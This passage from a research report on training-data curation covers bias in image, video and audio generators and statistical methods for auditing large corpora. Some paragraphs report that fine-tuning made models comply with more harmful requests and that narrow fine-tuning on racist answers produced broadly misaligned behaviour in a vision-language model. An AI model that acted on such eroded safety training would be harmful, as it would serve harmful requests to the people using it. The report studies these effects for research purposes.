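All the models in these experiments whose size is public have fewer than seven billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The little evidence available suggests that the effects grow with model size, though they could still shrink in larger models. When Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the comments reduced risky choices in the dilemmas by about 2 percentage points compared with the unfiltered model. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the reduction was 18 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but someone who had run only the smaller experiment might have concluded that the method didn't work.

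The tests of disposition are also artificial. Tice and colleagues' models chose between two written options. Minder and colleagues inferred their models' preferences from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. A model that picks the honest option in such a test might still act dishonestly during a long task with real tools and a deadline.

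Commercial models also go through far more post-training than these models did, and post-training can hide or undo the effects of pretraining. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the models made the safer choices in the dilemmas only when the post-training answers were in the same voice as the comments. Ordinary answers to the same questions removed most of that benefit. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60% made the models harder to jailbreak but barely changed their values.

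Further training on chemistry lessons made every model comply with more direct harmful requests, raising the requests' success rate from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead on values but were not clearly better at resisting these requests. Mixing in some of the original safety examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, repaired most of the damage in all the models.

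None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. AI companies now use it heavily, and it can weaken good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from Anthropic's models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained several versions of a small Claude model on different documents, some of them about the principles Claude should follow, and then applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started out better behaved remained so throughout. However, the training on those documents came after the original pretraining, and reinforcement learning that rewards only finished work, such as code that passes its tests, might weaken good behaviour more.

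## Effects on dispositions: video, image and audio models

Researchers have run few controlled experiments like these on models that work with pictures, video or sound. The strongest evidence would come from pretraining otherwise identical models on different data. Comparing one model before and after post-training can show what post-training changed, but shows little about the effect of the pretraining data. Most published studies test finished models, which can show what the models tend to depict but can't separate the effect of the data from everything else the developer did.

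### Filtering the images for DALL-E 2

The clearest experiment, from 2022, used still images. While preparing the image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed training images that showed sex or graphic violence. To check the filters, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the original images and one on the filtered images. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filtered model generally produced less explicit material on request, as intended, but it also showed fewer women in some roles. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

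OpenAI suggests two reasons. Images on the web may show women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the filters may have been biased. The filters were also deliberately strict. They removed roughly 5% of the images, and most of those didn't break the company's rules.

The filters did not use captions, so the captions gave a separate measure of what had been removed. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses, a much smaller change than the one in the pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed far more of some kinds of pictures of women than others, or the generator may have exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI gives no counts for the generated pictures and describes only one model of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

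The company then corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the original dataset or the filtered one, and calculated:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image that the classifier rates as 80% likely to come from the original dataset gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. In effect, this divides each group's count by its pass rate. In the earlier example of the doctors, 50% of the clips of men and 30% of the clips of women passed the filter, so the weights would be 2 and 3.33. The 30,000 clips of men would count as 60,000 and the 12,000 clips of women as 40,000, which restores the original proportions.

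The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A very accurate one would learn exactly which images the filters reject, and would then not distinguish among the remaining images. OpenAI used a simple classifier that could recognize only broad categories. With the new weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. Further training with these weights also made the filtered model behave much more like the unfiltered one, which is further evidence that the filtering had caused the change.

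A video developer could use the same method without deciding in advance which groups to protect, but would have to keep a sample of the rejected clips. Reweighting can't restore variety, since 12,000 clips of women still show only 12,000 scenes however much weight they get. It also can't bring back a group that the filter removed completely, and it aims only to match the original dataset, including any stereotypes in it.

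A second pair of models shows the effect of removing near-duplicate training images. The earlier model reproduced training images a few hundred times across 50,000 test prompts. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. The model trained on the smaller dataset reproduced none in the same test, and people slightly preferred its pictures. This matters for video because several public datasets reuse the same YouTube footage.

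For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualization, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In an early trial, most of the people in the pictures were white, young and female. The trial does not show that looser filters reversed the bias, because the model and the rest of its data had also changed, and users had chosen the prompts.

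A brief search found no similar experiment with video or audio, though one may exist. *VidaForge* comes close with its matched generators, but it measured video quality rather than whom or what the videos tended to show.

### From human preferences to generated videos

The evidence about post-training is better. Many developers tune video generators using scores from a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender and ethnicity through this process with a test called VideoBiasEval. Their prompts combined 42 activities, such as baking and driving, with seven ethnic groups. A typical prompt asks for "an East Asian person" baking cookies and leaves the gender open. Three vision-language models then judged the gender and ethnicity of the main person in 16 frames of each video. In a check of 400 videos,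 their judgments mostly matched people's, though less closely for ethnicity than for gender.

Cai and colleagues first examined two collections of human preferences. In HPDv2, people favoured pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured pictures of women for 11 of 18. The Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence of a preference, because chance alone would produce at least 11 about a quarter of the time. The researchers then tested three reward models and used each to tune the same generator. They also trained two reward models on the same pairs of pictures, labelling the man as better for one model and the woman as better for the other.

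Their measure of gender balance is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The table converts this into the share of videos showing men. A reward model's preference is the average score it gave to men minus the average it gave to women, in standard deviations.

| Reward model used for tuning | Its preference for men | Videos showing men | Videos with the same gender in every frame |
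|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 88.5% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 98.3% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 94.4% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 94.1% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | Not reported |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | Not reported |

The last two rows are the best evidence here that data can change a video generator's dispositions, because the two reward models learned from the same pictures with opposite labels. Even activities with no obvious link to gender, such as sleeping, stretching and reading, shifted a lot. But the experiment changed preference data for post-training and left the pretraining footage unchanged.

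The size of the shift is harder to explain. HPSv2.1 favored women only slightly, yet it moved the generator further than a reward model with a strong preference for them. Some of the change may therefore come from the tuning process itself. A neutral reward model would have helped measure this, but Cai and colleagues did not train one because they expected it to leave the existing bias in place. Results also depend on what else goes into the tuning. A published generator tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models showed men 92% of the time, up from 88%.

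Tuning also made people's appearance more consistent from frame to frame. The share of videos showing a person of the same apparent ethnicity throughout rose from 57% to between 71 and 83%. Cai and colleagues warn that this makes stereotypes more persistent and harder to notice. That is a fair concern when nearly every video shows a man, as with HPSv2.0. But consistency isn't a bias in itself, since a person's face shouldn't change halfway through a video.

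For prompts that mentioned only "a person", the published score for over-representation of White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37 after tuning with HPSv2.0, but their share of the videos may have barely changed. The score is a group's share minus an equal share, which should be one-seventh for seven ethnic groups. Some of the other scores are too low to be possible on that basis. They make sense if the calculation included only groups that appeared at least once, so that an equal share was a quarter before tuning and a half afterwards. White people would then make up 89% of the videos before tuning and 87% afterwards.

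Pretraining footage can't easily explain the generators' strong skew toward men. Cai and colleagues examined WebVid-10M, a video dataset used to train two of the original generators. In its clips of the same activities, about 45% of the people were men, yet the generators showed men in 74% and 88% of videos. The researchers suspect the skew came from the image models on which the generators were built. This fits Zhong and colleagues' earlier finding that much of the skew came from a text encoder trained on captioned images.

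Developers can also collect preferences about harm. In *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues had people compare pairs of generated videos and judge separately which was more helpful and which was less harmful. The dataset has 51,691 comparisons, and the researchers used it to tune a generator. Whoever recruits the judges and writes their instructions is also curating the model's data, and a dataset of this size is still small enough for people to check.

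### Harmful fine-tuning with pictures

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that answers questions about images. The model had already had safety training, and the new data was 1,500 examples from a set of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it questions about everyday photographs and general questions without pictures. Another model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely misaligned). The figures below are averages of the worst of three answers to each question, so they aren't percentages of harmful answers.

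| Extent of fine-tuning | Questions with pictures | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small (rank 8) | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Large (rank 128) | 70.7 | 41.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.4 on the questions with pictures. The rank sets how many adjustable numbers the fine-tuning adds. At the lowest rank, a developer who tested the model only with text would have found almost nothing wrong.

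The gap could have causes other than pictures being inherently more dangerous. The two sets contained different questions, and every harmful training example included a picture, so the model may have learned to behave badly mainly when it received one. Asking the same questions with and without pictures would be a fairer test. The experiment also fine-tuned an already trained model on still images paired with deliberately racist answers. Pretraining on millions of hours of video containing a little scattered racism could have a very different effect. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

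### Tests of Sora and other finished models

*Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* tested OpenAI's Sora on 12 prompts, running each ten times. All the nurses and secretaries were women, and all the "muscular" people were men. Adding "It could be male or female" to a prompt for a chief executive still produced ten men. The paper attributes these results to prejudice in the training data, which the researchers had not seen. Ten videos per prompt are enough to reveal an extreme skew but not a moderate one, because an unbiased generator would still show the same gender in at least eight of ten videos about 11% of the time.

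For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), Sun, Saxon and colleagues generated 3,660 videos with Sora, mostly of faces on a plain background. They converted the videos into embeddings with CLIP and measured which groups were most alike. Videos of European Americans were closer to "pleasant" videos than videos of African Americans were, by 1.13 standard deviations. Videos of women were closer to the "pleasant" videos than videos of men were, by 1.07. Across 17 occupations, the association with men in the videos closely followed the real share of men in the job, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). The same comparison for race, using the share of White workers, gave a correlation of 0.83.

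CLIP learned its own associations from captioned web images, so some of the apparent bias could come from the measuring tool. Sun and colleagues found that human judgements agreed with CLIP about the direction of significant biases for occupations and awards, which makes those results more reliable. When they added an instruction to avoid bias, the results shifted towards women and Black people in every case. Sora already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, so the instruction strengthened those two stereotypes.

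Potter and colleagues tested seven video generators for several kinds of problems. The demographic scores in the table range from −1 to 1. A positive score means the generator showed the group too often when prompts involved social stereotypes.

| Generator | Harmful requests not refused | Harmful videos | Men | White people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 24% | 0.31 | 0.49 | −0.74 |
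| CogVideoX-5B | 100% | 36% | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.84 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 100% | 33% | 0.45 | 0.72 | −0.88 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 100% | 33% | 0.37 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| Luma | 75% | 17% | −0.23 | 0.59 | −0.79 |
| Pika | 97% | 40% | −0.23 | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Nova Reel | 37% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.72 |

All seven models showed too many young people and too many White people, but they differed on gender. The age pattern could come from a shared source, such as what people upload, a text encoder or an aesthetic filter that favours certain pictures, but the test can't show which. A low rate of harmful videos may reflect a lack of ability rather than restraint. VideoCrafter2 refused nothing, and Potter and colleagues think that generators often failed to produce harmful videos from disguised requests because they weren't capable enough.

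One result does point to a specific source. VideoCrafter2 sometimes generated watermarks from copyrighted training videos. Most dispositions leave no such mark.

Potter and colleagues found that, among 19 video-language models, larger ones showed stronger gender and age stereotypes but made fewer historical errors for the sake of diversity. All 19 favoured Black candidates over White and Asian ones in decisions such as hiring. Biased web footage alone seems unlikely to produce that preference, so post-training may have contributed, although the study did not test this.

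Counting people also misses bias in how a story unfolds. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave image models prompts about two people without specifying who played which role. Four commercial models assigned the roles stereotypically in 25.9% of photographs, and the share was 9.6 percentage points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in four-panel comics. The pictures showed a truck driver failing to help somebody because of incompetence, but an optometrist failing to help because of a busy schedule.

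Much of the rise may occur because comics require the model to assign the roles. In English comics, about 42% of results followed the stereotype and 41% reversed it. In Korean comics, 46% followed it and 34% reversed it, so a clearer bias remained. Video also has to show who does what, and a test that only labels the gender in each frame could miss which person is the truck driver and which is the optometrist.

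### Audio models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that generate sound from text in *TTA-Bench*. They used 300 prompts that described human sounds without mentioning gender, and software guessed the gender of any voice in the results. Tango produced male and female voices almost equally often. About 92% of the recognizable voices from Stable Audio Open were of one gender, but the published measure doesn't show which.

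Human listeners judged between 70% and 95% of each model's recordings to be toxic when the models were given 300 prompts for hateful, violent or otherwise harmful sounds. AudioLDM had the lowest rate, but that may simply be because it was bad at generating voices, since its recordings had no recognizable gender for 75% of the gender-neutral prompts.

The sources of most of these models' training data are public, but the models also differ in design, size and captions. Tango and Tango 2 are easier to compare because they have the same number of parameters, and Tango 2 adds training on preferences. Tango 2's gender split was 8.7 percentage points from equal, compared with 0.2 for Tango, and its toxicity rate was 95%, compared with 85%. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison. Tango 2 also follows prompts more closely, so its higher toxicity rate may reflect better compliance with harmful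 requests rather than a greater tendency to make harmful sounds unprompted.

### Why finished models can't reveal the cause

Suppose a commercial video generator shows a man for nine out of ten prompts about a chief executive. The original footage could have had the same ratio. A filter could have removed more of the women, a captioner could have described men simply as "a CEO", or a reward model could have scored videos of men higher. The text encoder, which processes the prompt before the video model does, could also have added the association.

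The company may also change the prompt. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for prompts that mention a person but not their race or gender. After OpenAI introduced it, users were 12 times more likely to report that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. For DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the request before the image model receives it, and OpenAI tuned this rewriting to specify more diverse people. A balanced set of pictures from such a product would not be evidence that the training data was balanced.

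### Which findings from text should carry over

Video-language models are the most likely to respond to curation as text models do, because developers often build them on language models and their answers are text. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining make a language model more likely to predict that AI assistants will behave well, and a video-language model built on it should inherit some of that tendency. Labels should also work, because a developer can put them in the captions that the model learns to write. Good behaviour learned from text is less certain to persist when the model receives a picture, because Gulati and Raval's model behaved so differently in the two tests.

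Generators don't act as assistants, so stories about AI in their training data would mostly affect how they depict robots. Removing precise knowledge from the data should work well. A generator trained without images of an extremist group's emblem is unlikely to produce it, just as O'Brien and colleagues' models did not infer the biology missing from their data. Violence is harder to remove because a generator could combine a knife, an angry face and a fall from three harmless clips into a violent scene.

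Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text, but this method has no good equivalent for generators. A developer can rewrite the caption of a filmed assault, but the generator still learns from the footage how to show one. Li and colleagues found that training on some toxic text makes a model easier to correct. Their explanation concerns how networks store rare concepts, so the finding may carry over to generators, but it would need to be tested in one before anyone relied on it.

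A robot's world model has to predict bad outcomes accurately, so findings about values matter less here. The most relevant finding is that training only on safe text left language models worse at handling harm. Yang and colleagues found that world models tend to predict success, and a safety filter that removed footage of accidents might similarly strengthen that tendency. If the training footage rarely shows hot oil spilling on somebody, a model may predict that a careless movement will end well, and a robot that plans with it could choose that movement. For these models, adding labelled footage of failures and accidents is probably wiser than removing it.

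### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would train several versions of a video generator from scratch on the same number of clips from one large collection. The text encoder, training settings and any still images would be the same for all of them. Five versions would cover the main choices:

| Version | Training data | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | A random sample | What does the generator show by default? |
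| Filtered | Clips that pass the usual quality and safety filters | How much does filtering change this? |
| Reweighted | The filtered clips, weighted to resemble the random sample | Can weighting undo the change? |
| Recaptioned | The filtered clips with captions from another model | How much depends on the captions? |
| Counterexamples | Filtered clips, with some replaced by scenes that contradict common stereotypes | Do good examples work better than removal, as they did for text? |

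Researchers would test each version before and after identical post-training. Open prompts, such as "a doctor is working", would measure dispositions. Prompts for "a female doctor" would show whether a version had lost the ability to depict one. People would need to check a sample of the results, since automatic judges may make the same mistakes as the captioners.

The test would need far more than ten videos per prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 71% men, as in the earlier doctor example, researchers would need about 290 videos from each version. They would also have to train each version more than once, because two models can differ by chance even when their data is the same. Training five versions three times each would mean training 15 models, which could take up to 1.5 million hours of processor time at the scale of Motif's generator. A smaller generator would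 need less processor time, but it would have to be good enough to show recognizable people.

Researchers could train matched video-language models on the same clips, then ask each one identical questions with the video, with a written description of it, and with neither. For robot world models, they could vary the share of failed attempts from 0 to 20% while keeping the tasks the same, then use Yang and colleagues' altered commands to measure how often each model still predicted success.

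The comparison before and after post-training matters most to developers because it would show when they need to fix problems. If filtering changed the generator's defaults but ordinary post-training removed the difference, they could correct most problems late and with little effort. If the difference survived, they would have to fix the filters, captions or weights before pretraining, because mistakes are much harder to undo afterward.

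## Auditing a corpus too large to watch

A developer has to know what the corpus contains to correct filters, captions or weights before pretraining. An audit checks this systematically using random samples, classifiers and searches. Samples and classifiers help estimate how common something is, while a search can prove that the corpus contains at least one example of it. None of these methods shows what a model will learn from the material.

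A finding applies only to the material the auditor examined. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which audits a collection of synthetic speech, separates the full set of records, the records meant for training, and 113 recordings the developers picked for quality review. It never uses a count from one group to calculate a rate for another. Similarly, if viewers report 10,000 videos and 300 turn out to be violent, the 3% rate applies to reported videos, and the rate for the whole corpus is probably far lower.

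An audit of the raw footage may also reveal little about what a model trains on, so a developer should sample the clips that survive filtering, in the proportions the model will receive them. A second sample from the rejected clips would show what each filter removes, much as Taylor and colleagues' audit did for aesthetic scores.

### Random sampling

Suppose an auditor watches a random sample of n videos and finds no example of some kind of material. If its true prevalence is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which that chance falls to 5%:

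(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of videos contains no examples of a given kind of content, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that content's share of the corpus at about three divided by the sample size. For 3,000 videos, the bound is 0.1%, so a corpus of 80 million could still contain up to 80,000 examples. At LAION-BVD's mean length of 10.1 minutes, watching the sample takes about 505 hours, or three months of full-time work.

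The bound barely depends on the size of the corpus, so a sample of 3,000 videos gives nearly the same bound for 80 million videos as for 8 million. Rare material is harder to rule out. To show that fewer than one video in a million has some property, an auditor would have to watch 3 million videos without finding an example, which would take about 250 working years. The bound also holds only if reviewers notice every example. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 3,000 videos rises to 0.125%, or 100,000 videos in a corpus of 80 million.

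Auditors also have to decide whether to sample videos or clips. Half of the videos in LAION-BVD last less than 3.5 minutes, but Hochlehnert and colleagues report that almost 7.5% last 30 minutes or more. Those long videos must hold at least a fifth of the footage, so they can supply far more than 7.5% of the training clips. Sampling clips would reflect this, and 3,000 clips of 11 seconds take only about nine hours to watch. Since some clips make sense only in context, reviewers should be able to open the full video when they are unsure.

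Many human checks are much smaller than this. Nahin and colleagues had two graduate students each label the same 100 videos from their filtered safety dataset of 48,337. Even if the check found no errors in those 100 videos, the dataset's error rate could still be 3%, or about 1,450 wrong labels. Small samples are more useful for finding large faults. If half the transcripts in one language were wrong, checking 20 of them would almost certainly reveal it, so an auditor could check every language in a corpus this way.

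### Searching where examples are likely

Stratified sampling divides a corpus into groups and samples each one separately. An auditor can use a classifier to group clips by how likely they are to contain the target material, then sample the likeliest groups most heavily.

Suppose 80,000 of 80 million videos are harmful. A classifier flags 800,000 videos, including 72,000 of the harmful ones. The auditor has time to watch 3,000 videos, and could either choose them all at random or take half from the flagged videos and half from the rest:

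| | 3,000 random videos | 1,500 flagged videos | 1,500 unflagged videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful videos the auditor should expect to find | 3 | 135 | 0.15 |
| Likely range for the number of harmful videos | 16,000 to 234,000 in the corpus | 60,000 to 84,000 among flagged videos | 0 to 158,000 among unflagged videos |

The stratified sample provides 135 examples to study and shows that the corpus contains at least about 60,000 harmful videos. But it does little to lower the upper limit on that number, because the classifier may have missed many more. A different kind of classifier, such as one that uses sound or the channel's history, could help if it catches what the first one misses.

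The auditor must also weight the results by each group's share of the corpus. Harmful videos make up 4.5% of the stratified sample (135 of 3,000), which is 45 times their true prevalence. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the 9% rate among flagged videos by their 1% share of the corpus, which gives 0.09%, and then adds the contribution from unflagged videos.

Audio developers have used classifiers to narrow the search for copyrighted music. *Stable Audio Open* (2024), which presents an open sound-generation model, describes using an automatic tagger to find recordings on the website Freesound that contained music. A content-detection company then checked only those recordings. The developers mostly removed field recordings with copyrighted music in the background. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), the developers of the later Stable Audio 3 used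 the same two steps. This greatly reduces the amount of checking, but if the tagger missed faint music behind traffic noise, the company never received the recording.

### Correcting a classifier's count

Running a classifier on the whole corpus avoids sampling error, but the count includes false alarms and omits harmful videos that the classifier missed. If a classifier flags a share q of the videos, then:

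q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of harmful videos that the classifier catches. Specificity is the share of acceptable videos that it correctly leaves alone. Solving for the true prevalence gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 2% of videos, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98.5%. The true prevalence is then 0.005 ÷ 0.885, or about 0.56%. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged videos are false alarms. The estimate changes greatly with small changes in specificity:

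| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Videos in a corpus of 80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 98.25% | 0.28% | 230,000 |
| 98.5% | 0.56% | 450,000 |
| 99.0% | 1.12% | 900,000 |
| 99.5% | 1.68% | 1.3 million |

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. If the classifier wrongly flagged 15 of 1,000 acceptable videos, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 97.5% to 99.2%. The prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.3%. The test videos must also come from the corpus, because classifiers can perform very differently on unfamiliar material.

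It is more efficient to have people check the flagged videos and use a different formula:

p = q × precision / sensitivity

If 254 of 1,000 flagged videos turned out to be harmful, the prevalence would be between about 0.50% and 0.62%, assuming the classifier's sensitivity was 90%. Watching the 1,000 videos would take about 168 hours. Sensitivity is the least certain part of this estimate, because measuring it requires harmful videos that the auditor found without the classifier. If the classifier caught only 45% of harmful videos, the true prevalence would be twice as high as the estimate.

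Similar problems affect counts of people. Girrbach and colleagues' classifiers labelled about 42% of the boxes drawn around people in LAION-400M as men and 35% as women. The remaining 23% had neither label, and that share is much larger than the gap between men and women. The gap may well be real, but its size depends on who is in the unlabelled group. For race and ethnicity, more than half of the boxes were "unclear". The correction formula can't help much there, because people often disagree about the right answer.

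### Searching text and video

Someone auditing a text corpus can build a full-text index, which records every document that contains each word. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), an open tool, supports this kind of search on large text corpora. The search gives an exact count, so if it finds no document with a phrase, the phrase isn't in the corpus. It misses paraphrases, misspellings, code words and translations unless the auditor thinks to search for them.

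For video, the nearest equivalent is embedding search. A model such as CLIP turns both the frames and a written query into embeddings, and the search ranks frames by how closely they match the query. An auditor can also search with an example picture, which is useful for a symbol that has no common name. At 768 numbers per embedding and two bytes per number, storing one embedding for each of LAION-BVD's estimated 1.8 billion clips would take about 2.8 terabytes, and storing one for every second of footage would take about 75 terabytes.

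| Method | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text index of a text corpus | Every document with an exact word or phrase | The same idea in other words |
| Full-text index of transcripts and captions | Things that people said or a captioner mentioned | Everything missing from the transcripts and captions |
| Embedding search of frames | Pictures that resemble a description or an example | Sound, the order of events, and things the embedding model represents poorly |
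| Clustering of embeddings | Common kinds of footage that nobody thought to search for | Rare clips inside large clusters |

Embedding search returns results even when the corpus has no real match, and the ranking doesn't show where the real matches end. An auditor who finds nothing relevant in the first 500 results can't conclude that the material is absent. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that models trained on their video frames should suit similarity search. In a standard test of matching captions with photographs, the best of these models put the right picture among its first five results 63% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide because audits usually look for a type of picture rather than one particular picture. A better check would be to add 100 known examples to the index and count how many appear near the top.

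Clustering groups similar footage, so a person can watch a few clips from each group without needing a query. With 1,000 clusters, watching ten 11-second clips from each would take about 31 hours. But each cluster would contain an average of 1.8 million clips, and something that appeared in one in every 1,000 of its clips would have only a 1% chance of being among the ten.

Embeddings can also help reviewers find mistakes in audio datasets. *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (2025) describes ranking recordings by how likely they are to be off-topic, near-duplicates or wrongly labelled. Reviewers found near-duplicates up to 34 times faster this way. Existing general-purpose audio models worked better than models trained on the smaller datasets under review, so auditors may not need to train their own.

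### What audits of audio and text have found

*Sound Check* is the broadest audit of audio datasets. Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2024) read 149 papers, identified 175 datasets and examined seven of them closely. The 2025 version examines nine this way, including AudioSet (ten-second YouTube clips) and LibriVox (old books read aloud by volunteers).

Agnew and colleagues relied mostly on transcripts. In all but one of the datasets, "man" appeared two to ten times as often as "woman". "Muslim" appeared about a thousand times in total, and "nonbinary" 24 times. Word counts show whom people talk about, which may differ from who is speaking. None of the nine datasets documented the speakers' race, disability or sexual orientation.

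A text classifier flagged about 1 to 3% of each dataset as toxic, which adds up to hundreds of hours. The correction formula shows that false alarms alone could produce a 2% flag rate if the classifier's specificity were 98%. If the classifier missed a lot of toxic content, the true amount could be higher than what it flagged.

Three of the researchers also listened to samples and noticed problems that a transcript search would not reveal. Some AudioSet clips were tagged "bicycle" because a bicycle was visible, although it made no sound. The tag "funny music" appeared on non-Western music. Many of the clips had fewer than 1,000 views, and some showed children talking to the camera. In Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers reading sentences, listeners could hear the keyboard click that ended a recording, and a speech model might learn to reproduce it. A larger audit should measure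 how common these problems are, because the researchers' observations don't establish that.

Because the researchers relied on transcripts, they left out most of the speech they counted. VoxPopuli, a collection of recordings from the European Parliament, accounts for 400,000 of the 573,522 hours, and they excluded it because people had transcribed only a small part. They also excluded Spotify's 100,000 hours of podcasts, which the company had withdrawn. Even where transcripts exist, they contain little text for the size of the files. AudioSet has about 52 million spoken words in 2.5 terabytes, while the web text corpus C4 has 153 billion words in less than a third of the space.

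*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more systematic procedure for text and images. An auditor asks who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. The auditor also records how much effort each analysis takes and whether it uses the data directly or depends on a classifier's predictions.

The researchers tried this on C4 and found 110,000 mentions of old age, which were strongly associated with words such as "dementia" and "degeneration". Deleting those documents would leave even less text about older people, so the researchers suggest adding other material or testing the trained model for the same association. In LAION-400M, terms for sexual identities were strongly associated with sexual topics, so filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some of these terms. An audit that checked only who is in the data, or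 only how much of it is sexual, would have missed this risk.

### Audits of video are scarce

The American research institute Ai2's catalogue, *Data Auditing Resources for Foundation Models*, lists 11 resources for text, six for images, two for speech and one for video. Most of the recent checks of video datasets measure technical quality or how well the datasets work as tests. *SpatialVID* (2025), which introduces a dataset for teaching models about three-dimensional space, compares its clips with those in Panda-70M for brightness, visual appeal and motion. More than 80% of Panda-70M's videos had too little motion for software to reconstruct the scene. *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (2025) examines 12 video benchmarks by having a model describe the objects and activities in eight frames from each video. It aims to remove test videos that a model could classify from the objects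 alone.

In the largest recent investigation of where video datasets come from, Alex Reisner, a journalist at The Atlantic, examined more than a dozen datasets and found at least 15 million YouTube videos. The datasets usually omit titles and channel names, so he extracted the video identifiers and looked them up on YouTube, according to Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025).

Nieman Lab (2025) used the resulting search tool to count videos from news organizations. It found more than 88,000 from Fox News channels, about 70,000 from ABC News and its morning show, and more than 55,000 from Bloomberg. Among political commentators, it found more than 15,000 videos from David Pakman and 11,000 from The Majority Report, both progressive. It found 460 from Ben Shapiro and none from Steven Crowder, both conservative.

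These numbers don't establish that the datasets lean left. They cover only a few commentators, and Fox News had more videos than any other news organization in Nieman Lab's examples. Some channels also publish far more than others. The Majority Report often uploads five videos a day, so 11,000 videos would take about six years at that rate. A fair comparison would divide each count by the number of videos the channel had online when the developers collected the data. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) also reproduces a warning from The Atlantic that companies may have left out some of the listed videos when they trained their models.

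Looking up identifiers takes little work because nobody has to watch the footage, but it shows only where the footage came from. An auditor could learn more by asking Díaz and colleagues' three questions. For LAION-BVD, the auditor could read the channel, upload date and language tag where they exist. The auditor would need classifiers to identify who appears, what they are doing and whether the scene is violent, and would have to correct each result as described above.

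The auditor would also need a baseline for the results. Zheng and colleagues run TubeStats, a public website that shows where a given number of views, likes or comments would rank among all YouTube videos. A video with 150 views, for example, is at the 68th percentile. Entering the median view count of LAION-BVD would provide the missing test of how strongly a crawl of links favours popular videos.

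### Deleted videos and restricted access

Many public datasets contain only links, which can fail quickly, so an auditor may not be able to check the same videos that the developer used. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) covers songs published over six months on two AI music services, Udio and Suno. By the time the researchers submitted the paper, 4.59% of the Udio links and 1.02% of the Suno links no longer worked.

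Losses of this size matter mainly because they aren't random, since platforms deliberately remove harmful videos. Suppose 80,000 videos in a corpus of 80 million were harmful when the developer downloaded them, and the platform later deleted half of those. An auditor who followed the links would find that 0.05% of the corpus was harmful instead of 0.1%, even though a model trained on the original downloads would have been trained on all 80,000. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample of the downloaded files for auditors.

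Access to the files is often limited too. Anyone can obtain LAION-BVD's links and captions, but only research institutions that accept its terms can download the videos. Zheng and colleagues report that contracts for the platforms' official research tools often require researchers to get approval for each study and submit their work to the company before publishing. The data from these tools may also be unreliable. TikTok offers researchers a function for drawing random videos, but an earlier audit found that more than 55% of the results had been posted on Saturdays, compared with the roughly 14% expected from an even spread over the week.

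Collecting videos independently can breach a platform's terms of service. The researchers who studied AI music collected them anyway, arguing that European copyright law allows a publicly funded research group to do so. A journalist or a private auditing company might not be able to make that argument.

### Distressing and illegal material

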